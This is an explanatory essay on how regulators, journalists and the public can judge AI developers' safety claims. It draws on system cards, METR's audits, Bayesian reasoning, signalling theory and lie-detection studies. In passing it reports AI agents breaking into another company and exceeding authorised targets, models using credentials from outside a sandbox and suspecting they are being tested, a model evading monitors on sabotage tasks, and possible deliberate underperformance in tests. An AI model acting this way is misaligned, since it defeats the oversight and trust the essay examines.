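# How outsiders can assess AI developers' safety claims without seeing inside the company

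## What AI developers claim about safety, and what outsiders can see

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many have a safety framework, a policy in which the company names the dangers it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking, and states what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. With each major model, developers also publish a system card, a long report on the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Most of the evidence behind these documents stays inside the company, so regulators, journalists, investors and the public have to judge the claims from what they can see. Sometimes they have the help of an audit, in which an independent party uses non-public information to check a company's claims or practices against a standard.

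One sentence from September 2026 gives an idea of how much can lie out of sight. Among the dangers in Anthropic's framework is AI that speeds up the development of further AI, because risks would then grow faster too. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5, the company stated that its internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. To confirm this, a reader would need to see:

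- the definition of "pace of development", the baseline period, and how long a speed-up must last before Anthropic counts it as sustained;
- the measures themselves, which for an earlier Anthropic report included internal test suites for AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models;
- the scores of models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released;
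- the method for separating AI's contribution from that of more computing power, more staff or better ideas;
- any results that pointed the other way, and the full findings of the outside testers, which Anthropic described as consistent with its own.

METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that a combined index of the company's test scores had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This does not settle whether Anthropic's September claim was right, because the interval includes 2 and the figure covers acceleration from every cause, while the claim concerned only AI's share. Readers cannot recalculate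 the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

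### Four types of claim

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separates a level called CB-1 from a higher one called CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. Developers report in system cards which thresholds a model has reached. Outsiders take part in some of the testing, but much of it remains in-house, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company that sells the model usually also picks the tests and writes up the results.

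These documents make claims about what a model can do, how it behaves, what the company does now, and what the company will do in future. These four types of claim need different checks.

The judgement that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities is a claim about what a model can do, and testers can check such claims by giving the model the task and looking at the result. A single success proves that a model can do something. Reassuring claims about capability are nearly always that it cannot, which is harder to show because even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked badly or gave it the wrong tools. Deciding what a score means also takes judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a biology exercise from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions,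 up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2. The blogger agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict.

Claims about a model's behaviour are claims about frequency, because a model may be able to do something but seldom do it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Checking such a claim requires sampling, and a 0% result is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If a model oversteps with probability *p* in each independent case, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row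 is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, an agent that ran a million times a day would overstep about 3,000 times a day.

Safety claims based on test results depend on the model behaving in use as it did in the tests. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that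 this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Claims about company practice cover testing, security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers and users don't intend, wherever outside customers run the model with tools. Nobody can confirm this by talking to the model. Outsiders would have to inspect logs, configurations and contracts, and interview the staff who run the system. Before the launch, OpenAI also said that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. An outsider couldn't confirm that by talking to the model either, and would need both the safeguards as they then stood and the record of what the agents did.

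Outsiders can check a company's claim about the future only by waiting and comparing it with what happens. OpenAI said before launch that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would go first to a group of testers, and McCandlish promised a further report on the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". Outsiders can check such promises only if they name an act and a date or condition. They also need the wording that was in force at the time, because developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

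A headline claim usually combines these types of claim. In the same report, Anthropic split its case on the risk from misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, another is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and others are that the company's own measures are likely to mitigate various harms. To test "the risk is low", a reader first has to separate it into its component claims.

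### Three ways a claim can fail

A developer's safety claim can leave readers with a false belief in three ways. The speaker may lie, be mistaken, or say something true in words that lead readers to infer too much. Only lying is a matter of honesty, so someone who asks only whether a company's executives are honest will overlook errors and loose wording.

Mistakes are common, and developers correct some of them in public. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it the next day, removing, among other things, a quotation that had come from a different model. Other revisions change a main conclusion. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by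 misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

It can be hard to tell a mistake from a difference of judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both had seen the private data, and METR wrote of its wider assessment that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. A claim can also be right but badly supported. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of the sample size and framing of the staff survey. The risk may still have been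 low. In the April card, Anthropic had conceded part of the difficulty, writing of its similar judgement on Mythos Preview that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

Without any access, a careful reader can do most by examining how a claim is worded. Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5 that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being a way of getting a model past its safeguards. That statement could be true after a month of expert attacks or an afternoon of casual testing, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. OpenAI's statement about monitoring could lead readers to infer that the monitors would catch a misbehaving model. To its credit, OpenAI reported in the same overview that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

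In November, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, that it believed internal use of the model did not speed up its research by a factor of 2. A day later, the company updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It disclosed there that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research, because the threshold applies where the company will "observe or expect" a given acceleration, and it now expected one. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a present model and the second future ones, but someone who read only the card could easily have thought that the threshold had not yet been met. Thezvi goes further than the filing, arguing from METR's estimate that the threshold "has been met here and now". Anthropic says in the filing that its determination rests on what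 it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

When a developer's published safety claim appears to be false, the developer may have lied or made a mistake, or readers may have read too much into it. To tell which, outsiders need evidence of what the developer knew at the time, and that evidence is rarely public.

### Who the outsiders are, and what they can get

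Outsiders differ a great deal in what they can compel. The table gives the usual position; the details vary by country.

| Outsider | Can demand | Can buy | Can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Documents and answers that a statute entitles them to | The public product | Anything beyond the statute, often including early access to models |
| Legislators | Testimony and records, where they have subpoena powers | The public product | Voluntary briefings |
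| Investors | Filings that securities law requires | A stake, and with a large one the leverage to ask for more | Internal test results |
| Journalists | Government records, under freedom-of-information laws | The public product | Interviews and documents, from companies or from insiders |
| Independent researchers | Very little | Paid access to models | Unreleased models, internal data, staff interviews |
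| The public | Very little, outside a lawsuit | The public product | Answers |

Outsiders who pay for access may not get the model that a safety claim describes. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards. When those safeguards block a request on cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, so a researcher who pays for Fable to test its most dangerous abilities will often be testing the older model. Organisations have to apply to Anthropic to use Mythos itself. Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise customers can use it without that approval, but only through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities.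 Paid access is still useful for studying how models behave. The start-up Gray Swan tracks 17 indicators across many developers' models and says that it funds its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

Outside evaluators need a developer's invitation to get deeper access. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. An evaluator in that position still depends on developers for future access, even though it doesn't rely on them for income.

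*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of this imbalance, reports that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether promised safeguards exist. It notes that most third-party assessments use only public information and products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test, whether its results hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. When developers do give assessors more access, they mostly do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues expect public evidence to become less adequate over time because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, publish less to avoid helping attackers, and build systems whose final answers reveal little about how they were produced. More capable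 models may also underperform in tests on purpose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits with deep access, graded by assurance level, meaning how much confidence a given audit can justify. The paper is a work of advocacy, and several of its authors belong to organisations that assess AI systems and would have more work if developers adopted the proposal. It does have some evidence that access helps. British and American government institutes tested systems before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. A developer has also described the problem in similar terms. McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast AI progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the frontier companies.

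## The theory of when a statement counts as evidence

Outsiders without access have to decide how far a company's statement should change their minds. A statement is evidence for a claim if companies are more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that difference, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns it into a number. The rule is simplest in odds form:

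odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds that the claim is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks a company's new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. Of companies with a safe model, 95% would tell the public that it is safe. So would 80% of companies with an unsafe model, many of them because they had missed the problem. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the statement should raise the reader's belief that the model is safe from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that 60% of companies with safe models, but only 15% of companies with unsafe ones, would let outside testers publish whatever they find. The likelihood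 ratio for doing so is 4, which on its own should raise the reader's belief from 50% to 80%.

| What the reader observes | Safe companies | Unsafe companies | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is safe, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company gives the reassurance | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Company gives no reassurance | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Company performs the act | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
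| Company does not perform the act | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

Readers learn little from the reassurance because nearly every company gives it, but they learn a lot when a company doesn't. Their conclusion also depends on the probability they started with, so a reader who began at 10% would reach only 31% after seeing the act.

In practice nobody has these percentages, because there are few frontier developers and outsiders seldom find out afterwards which models were unsafe. So they have to argue about whether a ratio is close to 1 or well above it. A statement can be true and still have a ratio close to 1. In the example, every safe company that gives the reassurance is telling the truth, but the reader can't tell it apart from most of the unsafe ones.

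### Repeated statements

A company's reassurance usually reaches the public several times, in a system card, a blog post, an interview and the news stories that quote them. A reader who multiplied the odds by 1.19 for each of ten repetitions would end up 85% confident. This would be a mistake, because a company that has made a claim once will normally repeat it whether or not it is true. Once the reader has counted the first statement, X, the multiplier for a second statement, Y, is

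P(Y | X, claim true) ÷ P(Y | X, claim false)

where P(Y | X, claim true) means the probability of Y given that the company has already said X and the claim is true. If the company is equally likely to repeat itself in both cases, the multiplier is 1 and belief should stay at 54%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved the same thing for a second expert who agrees with a first. He called the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Such an expert's agreement adds no evidence, even if they echo only 40% of the first expert's true claims and 40% of the false ones.

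A second opinion adds evidence if the person giving it would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. They may have reached it separately, such as through their own experiment, or they may have examined the first expert's reasons and been prepared to reject them. METR's agreement with Anthropic in July 2026 about the level of risk is of the second kind, since METR had been willing to criticise the company's February report. If an outside reviewer would confirm 90% of true reassurances and 45% of false ones (again invented figures), a confirmation doubles the odds that the reassurance is true, raising belief in it from 54% to 70%.

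Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. This objection matters most for groups of experts, where it is hard to know how much each has checked. A company's press releases are an easier case because the same organisation issues all of them.

### Cheap talk

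Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can still inform a listener if the two sides want similar enough things.

In the standard example of their theory, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let the number stand for how safe an AI system is. A reader sees the sender's message and decides how far to rely on the system, also from 0 to 1. The reader's ideal level of reliance equals the system's true safety, and the sender's ideal is that number plus a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the reader's choice and that side's ideal.

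If a company profits from release, its bias is how much more reliance it wants than the facts justify. Sales, a planned share offering or a race with a rival can increase this bias, and the prospect of paying for accidents can reduce it. Bias here describes the company's interests, so it can be large even if the managers are scrupulously honest.

A company cannot credibly report an exact number in this setting. If readers believed every number, a company with a true value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.10 would report 0.60. Readers would learn to subtract 0.10, and the company would then report 0.70. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

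The length of the intervals depends on the bias, because a company on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. In the worked case, each interval must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.1, three intervals would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so only two fit, with the boundary at 0.3. A reader who gets the lower message relies on the system at 0.15, the middle of that interval, and one who gets the upper message relies on it at 0.65. A company at 0.3 would like reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both.

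The upper message therefore covers everything from poor to perfect. The two messages still reduce the reader's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. When *b* is 0.25 or more, there is no lower interval, so all companies send the same message and readers learn nothing from it.

A fixed bias is a generous assumption. If a company wants as much reliance as possible however unsafe its system is, it will always choose the message readers trust most, and readers will learn nothing from it. Crawford and Sobel found that, under further assumptions, readers do better as their preferences and the company's become more similar, provided both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in the proof of the main theorem and confirmed that the theorem is correct.

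### Inferring bad news from silence

Some of what developers publish is easier to check than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the theory of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. The central result of that theory is much more encouraging for readers.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but not a false one. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is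 empty. Any seller with apples therefore has a reason to speak, and in the end every seller reveals the true number, a result economists call unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. If the salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should suspect that the product barely meets it. Likewise, if a developer knows a model's score on a danger test and discloses only that it fell below the threshold, readers should assume that it fell just below.

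The argument fails if readers cannot eventually find out whether a statement was true. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot verify this claim because "best" is too vague. "Safe" is also too vague to verify until a company defines it.

It also fails when disclosure harms the company. Suppose that companies' safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each company wants readers' estimate of its safety to be as high as possible, and that publishing the proof does a company as much harm as lowering that estimate by 0.1. A company at 0.15 would end up with the equivalent of 0.05 if it published, so it stays silent. Every company below 0.2 does the same, and readers estimate the silent companies' safety at 0.1, their average. If the harm were 0.3, 60% of companies would stay silent. Disclosure can harm AI developers because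 details of a test can help attackers or, as Anthropic argued for its redactions, competitors. Readers have difficulty judging these reasons because a company with embarrassing results could give the same ones.

Readers may also not know whether the evidence exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses the case of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives remained unclear some ten years later. People judging a witness often have to guess both the facts and what the witness knows, and unraveling then stops. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has run a certain safety test, scored on a scale from 0 to 1, and that publishing the result is free. Companies with results below about 0.41 can stay silent because readers can't distinguish them from companies that never ran the test, and readers will estimate every silent company's result at 0.41. If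 readers think it 90% likely that the company ran the test, the cut-off drops to 0.24. A published list of the tests a developer has run would therefore help readers even without the scores, because they would know which missing results to count against the developer.

Finally, real readers may be naive, unlike the very suspicious buyers in these theories. If readers treat a silent company as average, every company below the average gains by staying silent. Economists have run experiments to test whether people punish silence as much as the theory requires.

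### Costly signals

A company's actions can be informative even when its words are not, if those actions are harder or more expensive for a company whose claim is false than for one whose claim is true. Economists call such an action a costly signal. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 account of education, in which, as Milgrom describes it, talented workers try to signal their talent to employers. The signal works if studying is easier for talented workers, so that only they find a degree worth the effort.

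For a safety claim, let *B* be what a company gains if outsiders believe it. The act separates true claims from false ones when

cost if the claim is true < *B* < cost if the claim is false

Suppose, again with invented figures, that being believed is worth $100 million to a company. A company with a safe model will agree to open-ended outside testing if it costs $20 million in delay and staff time. A company that expects the testers to find something that would cost it $300 million in sales will refuse. Agreeing is evidence of safety because it would cost the second company much more than the first. Readers therefore learn little from a large safety budget that any rich company could afford.

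Spending that costs every company the same can still inform readers if companies differ in how much they gain from being believed. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) studied senders who can destroy some of their own money in addition to using cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make. He proved that as the maximum they can destroy approaches zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk alone. Small sacrifices should therefore change readers' beliefs very little.

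Delaying a release costs revenue, but it often isn't good evidence that the model is safe, because a company that has found a serious fault has more reason to delay than one that has found nothing. A delay is better evidence that the company acts on its test results, but even that evidence is weak if the product would have been late anyway or the company was short of computing power.

A company's admission of an incident is very strong evidence that the incident happened. If 30% of companies whose agents had broken into another firm would announce it, and 0.1% of other companies would wrongly announce a break-in, the likelihood ratio is 300. The admission is much weaker evidence of how the company's safety compares with its rivals', because companies that monitor their systems well find more incidents to admit. A company also has little to lose by admitting an incident once the victim or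 a journalist has the story, so it matters who disclosed it first.

Inviting outside evaluators meets the condition only if the company can't control what they find or publish. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, said that the companies were vowing to set their own auditing parameters and pick their own evaluators. If a company with an unsafe model can choose a lenient evaluator, it risks little by inviting one. Stosz now works at Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates models for developers, so he has a stake in such arrangements.

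Grossman considered warranties as another way to convince buyers when they cannot check a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers who dislike risk will conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. A developer could similarly promise to pay for harm that its models cause. The promise would be a poor signal about catastrophes, though, because no company can pay out more than it owns, which limits how much the promise could cost a company with a dangerous model.

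### Warnings of danger

Readers may find a company more credible when it says its own products could be dangerous, because it seems to be speaking against its interests. Critics reply that such warnings also serve the company. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent testing while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI companies were "creating a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers, at the expense of smaller rivals. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI.

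Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

A commercial or political motive brings the likelihood ratio of a warning closer to 1, because the company would have had a reason to give the warning even if the danger were small. The warning can still be true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, distrusts the companies' talk because he thinks it reduces the political will to act, yet he believes the danger is real. Anthropic's answer weakens the suggestion that it is warning because of the share offering, but a wish to hold back smaller competitors could be as old as its calls for regulation. OpenAI's answer is stronger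 because it refers to a pause in which the company lost training time, though recent incidents might have left it little choice.

The cheap-talk model assumes that a company has one audience and one bias. Real companies address several audiences, and may want customers to believe that current AI systems are safe while legislators believe that future ones are dangerous. A warning to legislators is therefore more credible when the company repeats it to customers and investors who might be put off by it.

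### Selective reporting

A company can also mislead readers by publishing only its best results, even if every result is true. Suppose that test scores for an average model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning safer. If the company runs three tests and publishes all of them, the published scores will average about 0.50. If it runs ten and publishes the best three, they will average about 0.82. If it runs a hundred and publishes the best three, they will average about 0.98.

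A reader who knows the number of tests can correct most of the distortion from seeing only the best results. The best three of ten would typically be about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. The other seven must lie below 0.73, so they average about 0.36, which brings the average for all ten back to 0.50.

Milgrom analysed the case of a buyer who can take in only *k* of a salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. This works only because the buyer knows *N*. Milgrom suggested that future work study what happens when the buyer cannot verify *N*.

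Outsiders are usually in that harder position with AI tests. They may not know how many versions of a model the company tested, how many ways the testers prompted it, or how many runs they discarded. On tests of dangerous abilities, a company benefits from low scores, so the runs to ask about are those in which the model scored highest.

Such incentives may have affected medical research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. We can't tell from these figures whether companies withheld bad results, designed trials that favoured their drugs or simply picked better drugs to study. Whatever the reason, readers could expect a favourable conclusion from nearly every company-sponsored report before reading it.

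### Relying on people who know more

Much of the evidence about AI models is too technical for most outsiders to judge, even when companies publish it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that laypeople can still have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think an expert has done the necessary inquiry. He thought that insisting on thinking for oneself is then often irrational, because an untrained person's judgement will be worse than the expert's.

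Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. An executive who vouches for a system card is likely to be in a similar position, and can sincerely pass on somebody else's error.

Hardwig thought that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this view but agrees that laypeople depend on experts. Bayes' rule supports Almassi's view, since an expert's statement is evidence whenever the expert is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false.

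Hardwig also allowed exceptions that apply directly to companies. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. Such doubts about the speaker matter more for outsiders than for other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. A developer's safety staff may know more about its models than anyone else, but they also have an interest in whether those models are judged safe.

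The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people should aim to place trust well, which includes withholding it from those who do not deserve it. Publishing more information does not achieve this unless people can check and question what they are told. She has since named competence, honesty and reliability as the qualities to look for. An outsider may have good evidence about one of these and hardly any about the others. For example, a company that reports its failures frankly gives some evidence of honesty, but the reports may also show that it is bad at preventing failures.

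Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: their arguments, other experts' views, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests, and their track records. Novices often can't assess the technical arguments, but they can sometimes see that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman regards as a fallible sign of greater expertise. An outsider who can't evaluate METR's criticisms of a risk report can at least check whether Anthropic responded to each of them. Goldman warns against judging by quick and polished delivery, since a well-coached witness may speak that way without knowing more. Some philosophers object that using his criteria well already takes expertise.

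Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the expert was right. Outsiders can later check some of what AI developers say in the same way, above all [their pledges to do something by a given date](), which can be compared with what the companies did.

A good record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low, just as a short run of clean tests is. Ten releases without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely if there is no risk as if the risk is 1% per release. That likelihood ratio is lower than the one for the company's reassurance in the first example.

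## Experiments on detecting lies, reading silence and paying auditors

The theory describes what careful readers should conclude from a company's words, its silence and its choice of inspectors, but real people may behave differently. Psychologists have measured how well people can spot a lie by watching and listening to the speaker. Economists have tested in the laboratory what people infer when someone withholds information. In India, economists and a state regulator changed who chose and paid the inspectors of polluting factories, then compared the inspectors' reports with independent measurements. None of these experiments involved AI companies, so their results apply only to the extent that the situations are similar.

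### How well people detect lies

People who watch an interview with an AI executive often form a view of whether the executive was sincere. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) measured how reliable such impressions are by combining the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. It covered 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers.

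In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker and about 52 seconds long. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training, lie detector or other aid. In most studies half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On average the judges were right 54% of the time. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61.3% of the true statements but only 47.6% of the lies. Since they believed the other 52.4% of the lies, a judge's verdict that a speaker is honest has a likelihood ratio of 61.3 ÷ 52.4, or about 1.17. That verdict should raise belief in a statement from 50% to 54%, no more than the company's bare reassurance did in the earlier invented example.

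A verdict that the speaker is lying is hardly better, since judges are only about 1.23 times as likely to reach it when the speaker is lying as when the speaker is telling the truth. If one statement in ten is a lie, 88% of the statements that judges call lies will still be truthful.

Bond and DePaulo saw some value in people's ability to detect lies. Average accuracy is reliably above 50%, and by the measure psychologists use to compare findings, the effect is larger than about 60% of those in social psychology. That makes the ability worth studying for psychologists, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to believe one statement.

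Average accuracy also varies little between studies. No group of judges in the meta-analysis scored above 73%, and after allowing for chance, accuracy typically differed between studies by about 4.5 percentage points.

The judges' accuracy depended somewhat on what they could see and hear. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone, and 54.0% with both. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker. A reader of an executive's testimony therefore loses little by not seeing the executive's face. Transcript readers were also somewhat less inclined to believe the speaker than people who watched with sound, although this result rests on only five comparisons.

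### Why a sincere manner proves little

Researchers have examined 158 possible behavioural signs of lying. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest generally had only a weak one. Yet Levine (2018) noted that people all over the world believe, for example, that liars avoid eye contact, and Vrij (2019) described mistaken beliefs about body language and lying as very hard to correct.

Bond and DePaulo suggested that people hold a double standard about lying. People imagine others' lies as shameful, so they expect a liar to look anxious and guilty. When they lie themselves, they usually have a justification ready and feel little guilt. If this is right, an executive who has come to regard an exaggeration as normal business practice will show few of the signs viewers look for.

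People judging honesty also respond to how competent a speaker seems, which has no necessary link with honesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. This favours a fluent chief executive over an engineer who hesitates because the facts are complicated. Goldman's warning about polished delivery therefore applies to judgements of honesty as well as expertise.

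Evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make lies easier to detect. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, the lies of motivated speakers were slightly easier to spot. But Bond and DePaulo found no meaningful difference between studies that used motivated speakers, where judges were right 53.9% of the time, and studies that didn't, where they were right 53.4% of the time. Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. On silent video, judges classed unmotivated speakers as truthful 54% of the time and motivated ones 47% of the time. An executive who looks nervous at a legislative hearing may therefore be honest but have a lot to lose.

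Executives usually prepare for such occasions, and preparation made lies slightly harder to detect in the experiments that varied it. Judges who had seen a speaker before were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. They may also have become more trusting, since judges across the literature were more likely to believe familiar speakers. Someone who has watched many hours of a chief executive's interviews could have both this small advantage and the same bias toward believing the speaker.

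Professional experience does not seem to help. Police officers, judges and other professionals average 55.5% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence isn't a guide to accuracy either. Bond and DePaulo later looked for people with exceptional ability. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest scores could be if a large number of people simply guessed.

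In 11 studies, people who talked with the speaker were not significantly better at detecting lies than people who only observed. These experiments didn't test skilled questioning, however. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges or gave them systematic aids, so their average doesn't cover an investigator who can compare answers with a company's internal emails. It also doesn't cover computer analysis of the wording of earnings calls, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the speaker. To get useful evidence from an executive, an interviewer should ask for details that others can check later, such as which version of a model the company tested and on what date.

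The experiments isolate the skill of judging whether a speaker is lying, because the researchers knew which statements were lies and the judges had almost no evidence besides the speaker. Most of the judges were college students, and many of the lies were told with little at stake. Executives at a company preparing to sell shares have far larger incentives than a laboratory can offer, and very high stakes might have effects that these studies missed.

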